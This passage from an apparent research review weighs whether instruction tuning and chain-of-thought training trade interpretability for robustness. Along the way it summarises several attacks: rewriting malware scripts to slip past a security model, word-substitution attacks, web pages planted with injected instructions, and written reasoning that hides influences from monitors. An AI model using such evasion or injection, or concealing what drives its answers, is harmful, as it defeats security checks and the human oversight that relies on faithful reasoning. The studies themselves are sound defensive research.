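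F is the set of all tokens, and v(S) is the probability of "spam" when the model sees only the tokens in S. Suppose an email contains two words, "free" and "invoice". The probability is 0.2 with neither word, 0.6 with "free" alone, 0.3 with "invoice" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "free" raises the probability by 0.4 when "invoice" is absent and by 0.6 when it is present, so its score is the average, 0.5. The score for "invoice" is 0.2, and the two scores add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A real email has too many combinations of tokens to test, so the researchers used an approximation that works with groups of tokens.

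The generalist Gemma model classified a professional newsletter as legitimate, although it was labelled as spam. Phrases such as "Industry News" pushed the model towards "legitimate" and outweighed words such as "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers infer that the model treated a formal style as evidence of legitimacy. Attackers can imitate that style, so developers can test whether formally written spam evades the model.

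The diagnosis is less certain than the individual attributions. The researchers chose examples by hand and did not measure how many errors the rule explains. They blame the formal style of the Enron emails, but the model they examined had also been trained on the more varied sources. Faulty labels add to the uncertainty. When the researchers used the same Gemma model to audit the data, its confident predictions contradicted the labels of about 18 percent of 54,743 emails. Some labels were plainly wrong, including one that marked an advance-fee scam as legitimate. But the model had been trained on these datasets, so the contradictions don't show how many labels were wrong.

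Bobe and colleagues also compared attention on pairs of emails that differed in one suspicious feature. One attention head spread its attention widely across a legitimate email but linked "action required" to "dear valued customer" when the email had a generic greeting. Other heads connected the parts of a threat or linked the word "here" to a numerical web address. These patterns are easy for a person to understand, which is evidence that a domain-specific model need not be opaque.

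However, the researchers do not show the heads' patterns before fine-tuning, so the heads may already have behaved this way. They also did not switch the heads off to see whether the classifications changed. The claim that fine-tuning created these detectors and that they cause the model's decisions therefore goes beyond the evidence.

### An inherited circuit in a security model

Unlike the phishing study, *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares two models and includes causal tests. The models are Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model built on the same Llama base. Both classified scripts in PowerShell, a language for managing computers, as malicious or harmless. Cisco notes that Foundation-Sec's training covered cybersecurity in general and did not specifically target this task.

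Fetterman used 293 pairs of malicious and harmless scripts that contained the same suspicious commands, so that a command alone did not show which script was malicious. Fetterman then swapped internal signals between the scripts to test which components mattered. Intervening on four attention heads in layer 12 of Foundation-Sec reduced the average raw-score lead of "malicious" over "harmless" from about 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the final answer in 87 pairs. The heads therefore contributed much of the evidence, although most answers stayed the same.

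Llama used the same early head and also combined the evidence in layer 12, which suggests that security training did not build a new detector. On 74 pairs, intervening on a small set of heads changed 24 answers in Foundation-Sec and 11 in Llama. Intervening on a broader set changed about 25 in Foundation-Sec and 36 in Llama. Foundation-Sec seems to have concentrated the decision in fewer heads, which makes its main route easier to trace. Counting changed answers may exaggerate this difference, because Llama started with a larger lead for "malicious" and so needed a larger shift to change its answer.

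The more concentrated model was also less robust. Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, for example by using another name for a command, assembling the command while the script ran, or changing capitalization. He used only scripts that the model had classified correctly before he rewrote them.

| Kind of rewriting | Foundation-Sec, malicious scripts missed | Llama, malicious scripts missed |
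|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Assembly while the script runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Changed capital letters | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

Foundation-Sec classified most variants correctly, and 16 of its 19 misses came from four techniques that each caused it to misclassify all four test scripts. These misses are clear counterexamples to its robustness, but four scripts per technique are too few to estimate how often attackers would succeed. Llama may have avoided misses partly because it was more inclined to answer "malicious". On an ordinary test, Foundation-Sec classified everything correctly and Llama classified 95.3 percent correctly, mainly because Llama did worse on harmless scripts. Comparing the models at equal false-alarm rates would separate robustness to rewriting from a general tendency to answer "malicious".

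In the missed malicious scripts that Fetterman examined, the attention heads still carried evidence that the script was malicious, but MLP blocks reversed the effect of that evidence before layer 13. If the hospital's model failed in the same way, it would detect a dangerous drug combination, but later processing would treat that signal as a reason to answer "safe". Someone who looked only for the warning signal would find it and might wrongly expect the model to answer correctly.

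Fetterman replaced the embeddings of a suspicious command with an average embedding and measured how the lead for "malicious" changed. For one download command, the lead fell by 1.60 in Llama but rose by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec, so in Foundation-Sec the command had come to count against a malicious classification. Foundation-Sec later missed all four scripts that used a different name for that command. But its other 15 misses involved commands that did not show such a clear reversal, so this test would be a poor substitute for trying rewritten scripts.

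Changing the prompt was also only a partial solution. When Fetterman prompted Foundation-Sec to judge a script by its overall purpose, it stopped missing scripts with the renamed download command, but its misses rose from 5 to 12 on a set of 43 scripts with changed capitalization.

These differences may not all come from security training. Foundation-Sec's developers continued pretraining the Llama base model on security texts and then applied their own instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was built from the same base model but with different instruction tuning, which could explain some of the differences. A cleaner test would apply the same instruction tuning to the base model with and without the additional pretraining on security texts.

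If security training was responsible, its effects were the opposite of what the claim predicts, since Foundation-Sec had a more concentrated main route and handled rewritten scripts less well. The main evidence behind its correct answers was easier to identify than the cause of its wrong ones. Fetterman found no single MLP block that explained the reversal, which seemed to build up across the first 13 layers.

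## Experiments with instruction tuning and chain-of-thought

The other half of the claim is that instruction tuning and training on chains of thought make a language model more transparent but less factually reliable. The written reasoning of models trained to reason before answering does seem to include more of what influenced their answers than that of other models, though not all of it. The evidence that such training harms factual accuracy is weaker, and the experiments that measured both accuracy and faithfulness found no consistent trade-off between them.

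### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

A common test of faithfulness plants a hint in the prompt. An experimenter asks the hospital's model a multiple-choice question about two drugs, then asks it again after adding, "My colleague thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the remark probably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the remark. The score is the share of influenced answers for which it does:

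$$F_{\text{hint}}=\frac{N(\text{switched to the hint and mentioned it})}{N(\text{switched to the hint})}$$

If the model changes its answer on 40 questions and mentions the colleague in 10 of them, it scores 25 percent. Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the experimenter also has to count how often answers change without a hint. Even a high score would not prove that the reasoning is complete, because the model could mention the colleague and still omit an influence that nobody planted.

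Other tests change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded steps or replaced them with meaningless filler. If a model gives the same answer after losing most of its reasoning, the missing steps probably did not produce that answer.

The rewording test checks for a different problem, in which the exact words carry information that the model can use but a reader can't see. The researchers reworded the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue. If the original wording had contained a hidden message, rewording would have destroyed it, and giving the model more of the reworded text should not have brought it closer to its original answer. On most tasks, more reworded text did bring the model closer to that answer, which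 suggests that hidden messages contributed little to the models' accuracy.

Experimenters can also look for contradictions. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether drug A is riskier than drug B and when asked the reverse, justifying each answer differently. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists this among the signs of unfaithful reasoning.

The tests that damage the reasoning are a flawed way to assess the claimed trade-off because they can count robustness as unfaithfulness. Suppose an experimenter inserts the false step "this drug does not affect bleeding" into the hospital model's reasoning. One model follows the mistake and calls the combination safe, while another still answers "unsafe" because it has learned the drug's effects. The second model scores as less faithful because its answer did not follow from the written steps, but a hospital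 would want that model. Training a model to ignore false statements could therefore lower its score on this test. The fidelity score that Crothers and colleagues criticised has the same problem, since it falls when a classifier's prediction stays the same despite missing words.

### What reasoning models reveal

This problem affects hint tests less because they check what the reasoning mentions. *Lie to Me* describes one such test on QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, three reasoning models that produce a long chain of thought before they answer. They were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without reasoning training. The test covered only hints about the user's opinion, on multiple-choice exam questions, so the advantage might not extend to other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found that reasoning models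 were generally more faithful, though not entirely faithful.

This is the best support for the idea that training on chains of thought makes a model more transparent. But a model that scores well on faithfulness can still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors from its reasoning. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that monitorability varies sharply between model families.

Transparency also depends on which text a person reads. Many reasoning models write a private draft before a visible answer, and *Lie to Me* cites work suggesting that the draft may be the more faithful of the two. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this difference in open-weight models. A hospital that could see only the visible answer might lose much of the transparency that the training had produced.

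### How fine-tuning affects faithfulness

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether further training changes the faithfulness of a model that already follows instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on medical exam questions, everyday reading comprehension and grade-school maths problems. The medical and reading data contained only questions and answers. The maths data also contained worked steps, because the researchers had struggled to improve maths accuracy by training on answers alone.

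They then had each model write out its reasoning, cut it off after 25, 50 or 75 percent of the steps, and asked for an answer. Their measure is how often the early answer matched the one that followed the full reasoning:

$$M_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{(\alpha)}=a_i\big]$$

Here aᵢ is the answer to question i after the full reasoning, and aᵢ with the superscript α is the answer after α percent of that reasoning. If M is 80 percent at α = 25, the last three quarters of the reasoning made no difference to 80 percent of the answers. A higher match therefore suggests less faithful reasoning. In separate tests, the researchers replaced the later steps with dots or reworded them. When the steps are reworded, a higher match suggests more faithful reasoning, because the answer depends on the argument and not on particular words.

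Fine-tuning Llama on medical questions or reading comprehension made its reasoning less faithful by all three tests, at each of the three adapter sizes the researchers tried. Llama models fine-tuned on maths, where the training included reasoning, were more likely to reason faithfully than those fine-tuned on the other data. Fine-tuning had little effect on faithfulness in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's answers hardly depended on its written reasoning even before fine-tuning, since they stayed mostly the same when the researchers removed much of it.

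The training reduced Llama's accuracy as well as its faithfulness. Accuracy fell on all the tasks when the model had to reason before answering. On a medical question about a contact-lens wearer with a painful eye, the fine-tuned model repeated in step after step that the patient had pain or blurry vision and needed immediate attention. The original model's reasoning was more varied but also poor. It described an ulcer in a photograph, which it could not see because it was a text-only model, and it argued for one kind of herpes infection but selected the other.

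The result fits the training, because examples with only a question and an answer teach a model to skip the reasoning. It is weaker evidence about instruction tuning in general, or about training on chains of thought. The match rates can also mislead, because a model that can answer an easy question immediately does not need its later steps, even if they describe its thinking accurately. Multiple-choice answers also match by chance more often than numbers do, which could partly explain why reasoning about maths looked more faithful than reasoning about medicine.

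### Training a model to pass faithfulness tests

Training aimed at faithfulness might strengthen it, even if ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to do better on one faithfulness test at a time, using either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), and measured the effect on the other tests. The table shows how the scores on 500 questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, changed after supervised fine-tuning.

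| Test that the training targeted | Cutting the reasoning short | Adding mistakes | Replacing steps with filler | Rewording steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | +0.050 | +0.046 | +0.062 | −0.015 |
| Replacing steps with filler | +0.048 | +0.049 | +0.055 | −0.028 |
| Rewording steps | +0.063 | +0.063 | +0.069 | +0.022 |

Training towards cuts or filler improved the scores on all the tests that damage the reasoning, but lowered the score for rewording. This may be because the model's answers became more sensitive to any change in the reasoning, which raises the score when a step is removed but lowers it when a step is only reworded. After DPO, however, the rewording score rose slightly for the same two targets, so the conflict is not inevitable.

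A separate score for parametric faithfulness, which concerns what the model has stored in its parameters as well as the text in its context, rose by 0.010 to 0.064 in all six combinations of these targets and training methods. Direct training can therefore improve several measures at once, but the gains are small. A model may also improve on one test of transparency and get worse on another.

### Tandem training

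Reasoning can be faithful and still be too difficult for a person to follow. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to reward reasoning that others can follow, without defining in advance what makes reasoning easy to follow. The paper calls a strong model's solution intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker model can take over at random points without making the solution fail.

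During training, the two models write each solution together. At the start of every word, the toss of a coin decides which of them writes it. Only the strong model learns. Each update adjusts its parameters θ to raise

$$\sum_{y} r(y)\,\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where x is the problem, y is a jointly written solution, and r(y) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the strong model writes something that confuses its partner, the partner will probably make a mistake, and the solution will earn nothing. The strong model therefore learns to write in a way that its partner can continue.

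The strong model in the main experiment was a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on grade-school maths problems. It had learned from its training data to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. The weaker partner was the ordinary chat version, which did not do this. Before tandem training, 99 percent of the strong model's answers contained the brackets, and after 20 updates none did. When the same model trained on its own solutions with the same rewards, the figure stayed at 99 percent, so the change came from writing with a partner.

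Accuracy fell from 39 to 33 percent over those 20 updates, but stayed above the partner's 24 percent. The drop seems not to come from the gain in intelligibility, because accuracy also fell from 40 to 34 percent in the model that trained alone and kept its notation. West and colleagues attribute it to the learning method, which discards wrong solutions and so gradually shifts training towards easier problems. When they penalised wrong solutions and gave less weight to the partner's words, accuracy fell much less and the notation still disappeared.

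The experiment demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence that the reasoning became easier for people to understand, because a person can easily read a calculation in brackets. "Intelligible" here also means intelligible to a particular partner. In another experiment, the strong model switched from English to its partner's language, which was German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and most English speakers would find that reasoning harder to follow. The researchers did not test whether the written steps matched the model's internal computation, so tandem training might produce explanations that are simple and easy for a partner to continue but don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

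### Instruction tuning under attack

Two older comparisons of models with and without instruction tuning gave conflicting results on robustness. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's T5 with Flan-T5, a version instruction-tuned on more than a thousand tasks. The models classified movie reviews as positive or negative. The attack used gradients to find the words in a review that most influenced the loss, then replaced them with similar words that raised it.

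| Parameters | Accuracy before attack, T5 | Accuracy before attack, Flan-T5 | Attack success rate, T5 | Attack success rate, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 84.8% | 84.5% | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| 220 million | 80.1% | 87.8% | 94.6% | 88.6% |
| 770 million | 90.5% | 91.4% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| 3 billion | 91.5% | 92.3% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| 11 billion | 93.5% | 91.2% | 47.5% | 66.0% |

The instruction-tuned models had higher attack success rates at four of the five sizes. The largest gap is doubtful, because the published figures for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 are identical to those Yang and colleagues give elsewhere for the ordinary T5 of that size. If the two rows were swapped by mistake, the instruction-tuned model was harder to attack at two sizes and easier at three.

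Yang and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 was easier to attack because its instruction tuning included data similar to the movie reviews. A model that understands such texts better may respond more strongly to the important words, which would make those words easier for an attacker to find. The researchers did not test this explanation. The attack also damaged the meaning of some texts, so a changed answer was sometimes reasonable. In one example, it changed "Waitress messed up 2 orders" to "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders".

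Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that the fine-tuned model generally coped better with attack. They altered the instruction and left the text to classify unchanged. Their changes included typing errors, synonyms, irrelevant additions and phrasing produced by translating prompts from other languages. The attacks did not use the models' gradients. Zhu and colleagues measured the damage by the performance drop rate:

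$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}$$

The two results can both be right because the attacks targeted different parts of the input. Instruction tuning exposes a model to many ways of stating a task, so a misspelled or awkward instruction plausibly does less harm afterwards. It gives no comparable protection against an attacker who changes the decisive words in a review.

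A base model that can barely follow instructions may fail when the instruction changes because it was already weak at the task. The performance drop rate can exaggerate this failure because it measures the loss relative to the starting accuracy. A fall from 10 to 5 percent accuracy gives a rate of 0.50, while a fall from 90 to 60 percent gives 0.33, although the second model lost six times as many correct answers. Llama 2's chat version was also trained with human feedback, so its advantage can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

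### Training on chains of thought and reasoning for longer

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports that supervised fine-tuning on chain-of-thought data improved reasoning but severely reduced general performance. To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers used a crosscoder. A crosscoder is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns one list of features for two models, so it shows which features the original and fine-tuned models share and which appear in only one.

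The analysis found that fine-tuning adapted shared features for reasoning tasks and suppressed features that only the original model used. The researchers then repeated the training while preventing changes to one group of features at a time. The model did not learn to reason when they protected the shared features, but it still did when they protected the features found only in the original model.

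If that result holds more widely, the loss of general ability is a side effect that better training could avoid. The researchers also strengthened features linked to reasoning in the original model, which raised its performance by 3.46 percent and supports their view that the fine-tuning drew on abilities the model already had. But they use "robustness" to mean keeping general abilities, so their experiment can't show whether a model resists attacks or keeps to facts under pressure. Training on chains of thought also lowered the accuracy of the phishing detectors that Bobe and colleagues studied.

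Once a model has learned to reason, giving it more time to do so can make it harder to attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used for reasoning. Each model's parameters stayed the same, so differences in its robustness came from the amount of reasoning, not training. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks they used.

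In the maths experiments, the attacker could write anything in a section of the prompt that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the section with many examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. Another used a program that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. The researchers also planted instructions on web pages telling a browsing model to output the word "COMPROMISED".

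As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks generally succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In some experiments, the success rate rose at first. Zaremba and colleagues connect this rise with earlier evidence that a model may need a minimum amount of computation to do what the attacker wants. For example, if the attacker wants the correct answer multiplied by 7, the model has to solve the problem first.

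Additional reasoning gave less protection when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers often found wording that made it unclear whether a safety policy forbade an answer, and in some settings their success rate did not fall as reasoning increased. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't determine what an ambiguous rule requires. The researchers also introduced an attack that tries to weaken the protection by making the model reason less.

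These results do not contradict the workshop paper, which concerns the side effects of training rather than the effect of letting a trained model reason for longer. They are evidence against the idea that reasoning in itself makes a model less reliable. Zaremba and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so a longer chain of thought may protect a model from attacks without correctly explaining its answer. It also gives people more text to check.

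### Keeping to facts when the user is sceptical

Factual robustness includes keeping to established facts when a user doubts them. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The prompts either asked about an established fact or presented a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept the question the same and varied the user's attitude from neutral to concerned to strongly sceptical.

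A language model judge scored the answers from 0 to 3, and the scores hardly changed. The answers stayed near the top of the scale for faithfulness to the scientific consensus, and few presented a settled question as an open debate. To detect smaller differences, Cheon counted phrases that assert the consensus. In the table, the first column of results compares strongly sceptical prompts with neutral ones on climate change. The last column shows how an assertiveness score changed over a five-turn conversation in which the user became increasingly sceptical.

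| Model | Change in rate of consensus phrases | Accuracy of a probe for scepticism | Change over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.119 | 100% | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.054 | 100% | −0.22 |
| Mistral | +0.002 | 72% | +0.17 |

Llama's answers stated the consensus almost three times as often when the user was sceptical. An independent judge also rated its answers to sceptical users as more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs. Expressions of concern alone had almost no effect on any of the models, so Llama and Qwen responded specifically to doubt.

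The probes used a model's hidden activations to classify prompts as neutral or strongly sceptical. They were perfectly accurate in some layers of Llama and Qwen but reached at most 72 percent accuracy in Mistral. As with the hospital model's ten matching answers, the same behaviour can have different causes. Cheon concludes that Llama and Qwen are actively robust, because they detect the scepticism and counter it, while Mistral is accidentally robust, because it largely fails to represent the scepticism.

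The evidence for accidental robustness is incomplete. The published confidence intervals imply that each probe's accuracy was measured on about 50 examples, so the figure for Mistral corresponds to 36 correct out of 50. A probe can also miss information that a model stores in another form or at another position in the text. Mistral did become more assertive after five turns of pressure, so the user's attitude was affecting its answers by then. Even a probe with perfect accuracy may only be detecting the sceptical words in the prompt, which would not show that the model uses them.

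Cheon tried to establish a causal link by copying Llama's activations from a neutral prompt into its run on a sceptical one. This restored the neutral behaviour in half of the items, and in 83 percent of those where the two prompts had produced different answers. But the overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), and Cheon does not treat the result as decisive.

Llama's behaviour also varied with the subject and the kind of question. Over five turns, its score fell by 0.38 when it had to state facts about the climate and rose by 0.50 when it had to rebut myths, so the small overall change combines two larger, opposite changes. On vaccines, scepticism slightly increased its use of consensus phrases when it stated facts (+0.049) and reduced it when it rebutted myths (−0.050). Cheon considers this reversal the most important result, because false beliefs about vaccines can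 do serious harm. However, a rebuttal with fewer consensus phrases is not necessarily wrong, and the reversal did not appear in all the models.

The experiment gives little evidence that instruction-tuned models abandon facts when a user pushes back, at least in a single exchange. It can't show whether instruction tuning made these models more or less reliable, because Cheon did not test their base models. Testing this would require giving the same sceptical prompts to the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model, while allowing for the base model's weaker ability to answer questions.

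### Whether the same training causes both effects

None of the experiments described here shows a single kind of training making a model's reasoning more transparent and its factual claims less reliable. Tanneru, Ley and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in three ways and measured its accuracy and the faithfulness of its reasoning. One of their benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

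Before this training, GPT-3.5 scored 0.64 for accuracy and 0.30 for faithfulness on TruthfulQA. One method raised accuracy to 0.83 and faithfulness to 0.35. The other two each gave an accuracy of 0.65, with faithfulness scores of 0.29 and 0.32. On a set of logic questions, the first method reduced accuracy from 0.47 to 0.38 and faithfulness from 0.40 to 0.38. One of the other two raised faithfulness on those questions to 0.49 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 0.46.

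The largest gain in faithfulness came with a loss of accuracy of only 0.01, far less than the stated uncertainty of 0.05. The increase in faithfulness on TruthfulQA is also small compared with its uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03, so these results do not show that the two properties reliably improve together. GPT-3.5 had been instruction-tuned before the experiment began, and TruthfulQA's questions do not include a user who insists on the wrong answer. A model could do well on TruthfulQA and still give in to the pharmacist who says that a colleague has confirmed the combination is safe.

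## Comparisons across released models and architectures

Whether robustness and interpretability conflict could depend on a model's size and design as well as its training. Researchers can look for such differences without training new models by comparing released ones, although these differ in many ways at once. The largest comparison found that bigger and fine-tuned models react less to changes in a prompt's format. It also found that a model can keep the same answer while the combinations of words behind that answer change, so a stable answer is poor evidence that the model reached it for the same reasons.

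### Splitting a score into the effects of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. They scored each model's support for the correct answer as v = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. The score is 0 when p is 0.5 and 2.0 when p is about 0.88. They masked the words of the question and its options in every possible combination and recorded the score each time.

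Comparing these scores reveals what words contribute together. For two words a and b, the joint effect, called an interaction, is

$$I_{ab}=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing)$$

where the last term is the score with both words masked. Suppose the hospital's model scores the answer "unsafe" at −2.0 with both drug names masked, −1.5 with only warfarin visible, −1.8 with only aspirin visible and 2.0 with both. Warfarin alone adds 0.5 and aspirin alone adds 0.2. The joint effect is 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 3.3, so the model is mostly responding to the combination.

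Now suppose someone changes "Answer" to "ANSWER" in the prompt, and the score with only warfarin visible rises to 1.6 while the other three stay the same. The final score is still 2.0, so the model gives the same answer with the same confidence. But warfarin alone now adds 3.6 and the joint effect has fallen to 0.2, so the model has switched from responding to the combination to responding to one name.

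For a larger set of words S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for every subset S′:

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(x_{S'})$$

Qin and colleagues also include effects that appear when any one word of a set is present, as with "terrible" and "awful" in a restaurant review. Together, the effects exactly reproduce the model's score for every masked version of the text. Qin and colleagues present this match as a theoretical guarantee of faithfulness, but it follows from the algebra and would hold for any function, so it can't show that the model computes its answer this way.

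Their finding that the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions nearly reproduce the scores is more informative, but that can still be too many interactions for a person to read easily. A question with 13 words to mask has 8,192 masked versions and 16,384 interactions of the two kinds, and 3 percent of these is about 490.

### The same answer for different reasons

In one example, the question was "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?" and the options were chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt changed the model's answer from dogs to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

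When a format change altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign. Another 43 to 47 percent kept their sign but more than doubled or shrank to less than half their size, which left 3 to 7 percent stable. When the answer stayed the same, more interactions were stable, but most still were not. In the cases the researchers illustrate, 60 to 80 percent were unstable.

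To compare models, Qin and colleagues average the relative change in the strong interactions over many questions and over pairs of five formats, T and T′:

$$\text{IPS}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{S\in\Omega}\frac{|I_S(T)-I_S(T')|}{\tfrac12\big(|I_S(T)|+|I_S(T')|\big)}\right]$$

Here Ω is the set of interactions that are strong under at least one of the two formats, after scaling to a maximum size of about 1. This interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS) is 0 if nothing changes and at most 2. An interaction that doubles contributes 0.67. The least sensitive model, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, scored 1.268, and the most sensitive, the base version of Mistral 7B, scored 1.752. If every interaction kept its sign and changed by the same factor, a score of 1.268 would correspond to a factor of about 4.5.

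The score probably exaggerates the instability, because any reversal of sign counts as 2. An effect that changes from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one that changes from 0.9 to −0.9. The method also has the usual weakness of scores based on masked text. Still, models with lower IPS, meaning more stable interactions, tended to give the same answer more often across formats, although an unchanged answer to a particular question is little guarantee that the interactions behind it were stable.

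### Four factors linked to lower sensitivity

Qin and colleagues link lower IPS to supervised fine-tuning, larger size, a dense architecture and examples in the prompt. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The table gives an example and an exception for each of the first three factors, which concern the model itself.

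| Factor | Example | IPS without the factor, or at the smallest size | IPS with the factor, or at the largest size | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, base and Instruct | 1.655 | 1.473 | OLMoE 7B rose from 1.711 to 1.723 |
| Larger size | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 1.684 | 1.268 | OLMo rose from 1.632 to 1.699 between 1 and 7 billion |
| Dense architecture | Qwen3 Instruct, mixture of experts (3 billion active parameters) and dense (4 billion) | 1.580 | 1.484 | Dense Mistral 7B scored 1.752, against 1.695 for Mixtral 8x7B |

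Fine-tuned models had lower scores than their base versions in 14 of 15 pairs. Size had a less consistent effect. The OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters all scored between 1.62 and 1.64. On the Mistral exception, the researchers note that Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token, almost twice as many as the dense Mistral model.

Adding examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity in every model tested, and the first example usually had the largest effect. Of the four comparisons, this one is closest to an experiment because the model stays the same. However, the published prompts with examples also include an instruction, absent from the basic formats, to choose one answer and reply with its letter. That instruction could account for part of the drop seen with the first example.

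The researchers propose a common mechanism. Interactions among few words (up to four of 13) were the steadiest to begin with, and all four factors steadied them most. Interactions among many words (nine or more) were the least steady and improved little. Interactions among few words are also the easiest for a person to understand, so fine-tuning seems to have steadied the more readable part of the models' behaviour along with their answers. That is the opposite of a trade-off, although people still have to find these interactions before they can interpret them.

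Some of this pattern may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one among nine words combines 512. If a format change shifted every score independently by a similar amount, an interaction between two words would typically shift twice as much as a single score, and one among nine words about 23 times as much. Interactions among many words could therefore look unstable and hard to improve even if the model did not process them differently.

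The main conclusions held when the researchers paraphrased or reordered open-ended instructions, though they ran those tests mainly on Llama 2 models and masked only selected words and phrases to reduce computation.

### What else differs between released models

Released models usually differ in training data, size and training method at the same time, so a correlation between IPS and one of these factors does not isolate that factor's effect. Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct are both dense, similar in size and fine-tuned for conversation, yet they scored 1.691 and 1.473. That gap is larger than any of the 15 gaps between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Qwen2 7B Instruct scored 1.368, and its successor, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, scored 1.565. Evidently, something outside the four factors, perhaps the training data, can matter as much as they do.

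The 50 models also amount to fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence, because 25 of them belong to the Qwen family and may share data and design choices.

Pairs of base and fine-tuned models offer better control, since both versions start from the same parameters. But developers often add other training after supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison can't separate the effects of each stage. The measurement can also differ between versions. The largest gap, 0.210, was between the two versions of Qwen2 7B, and the researchers used a different token to mask words in each.

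Qin and colleagues also compared the final hidden activations under different formats. By cosine similarity, the fine-tuned version was steadier in only 7 of the 15 pairs. Their conclusion that this measure is too coarse is plausible, but the claim that fine-tuning makes a model's internals steadier still depends on the measure used.

To test the effect of architecture, they compared four pairs of dense and mixture-of-experts models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the dense model was steadier in each pair. But one pair, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen2.5 3B, came from different generations, and in both Qwen3 pairs the dense model had a third more active parameters. The researchers suggest that a mixture-of-experts model may route the same words to different subnetworks when the format changes, but they report no measurements of this routing. The phishing experiment of Bobe and colleagues,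 which compared Llama, Gemma and Mistral, had a similar limitation.

### Attention heads that name the task

Comparing prompts within one model avoids these problems. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. They posed each task either as an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or through examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). The choice of prompt could change a model's accuracy on opposites by a factor of four.

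To find out why, they used the logit lens to translate each attention head's output into words. This method applies the model's final step, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, directly to the head's output. Some heads' outputs translated into words for the task. On the capital cities task, one head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "cities", and on the opposites task, other heads gave "opposite" or "reverse". A head counts as a lexical task head if, in at least 10 percent of prompts of one style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a prepared list for the task.

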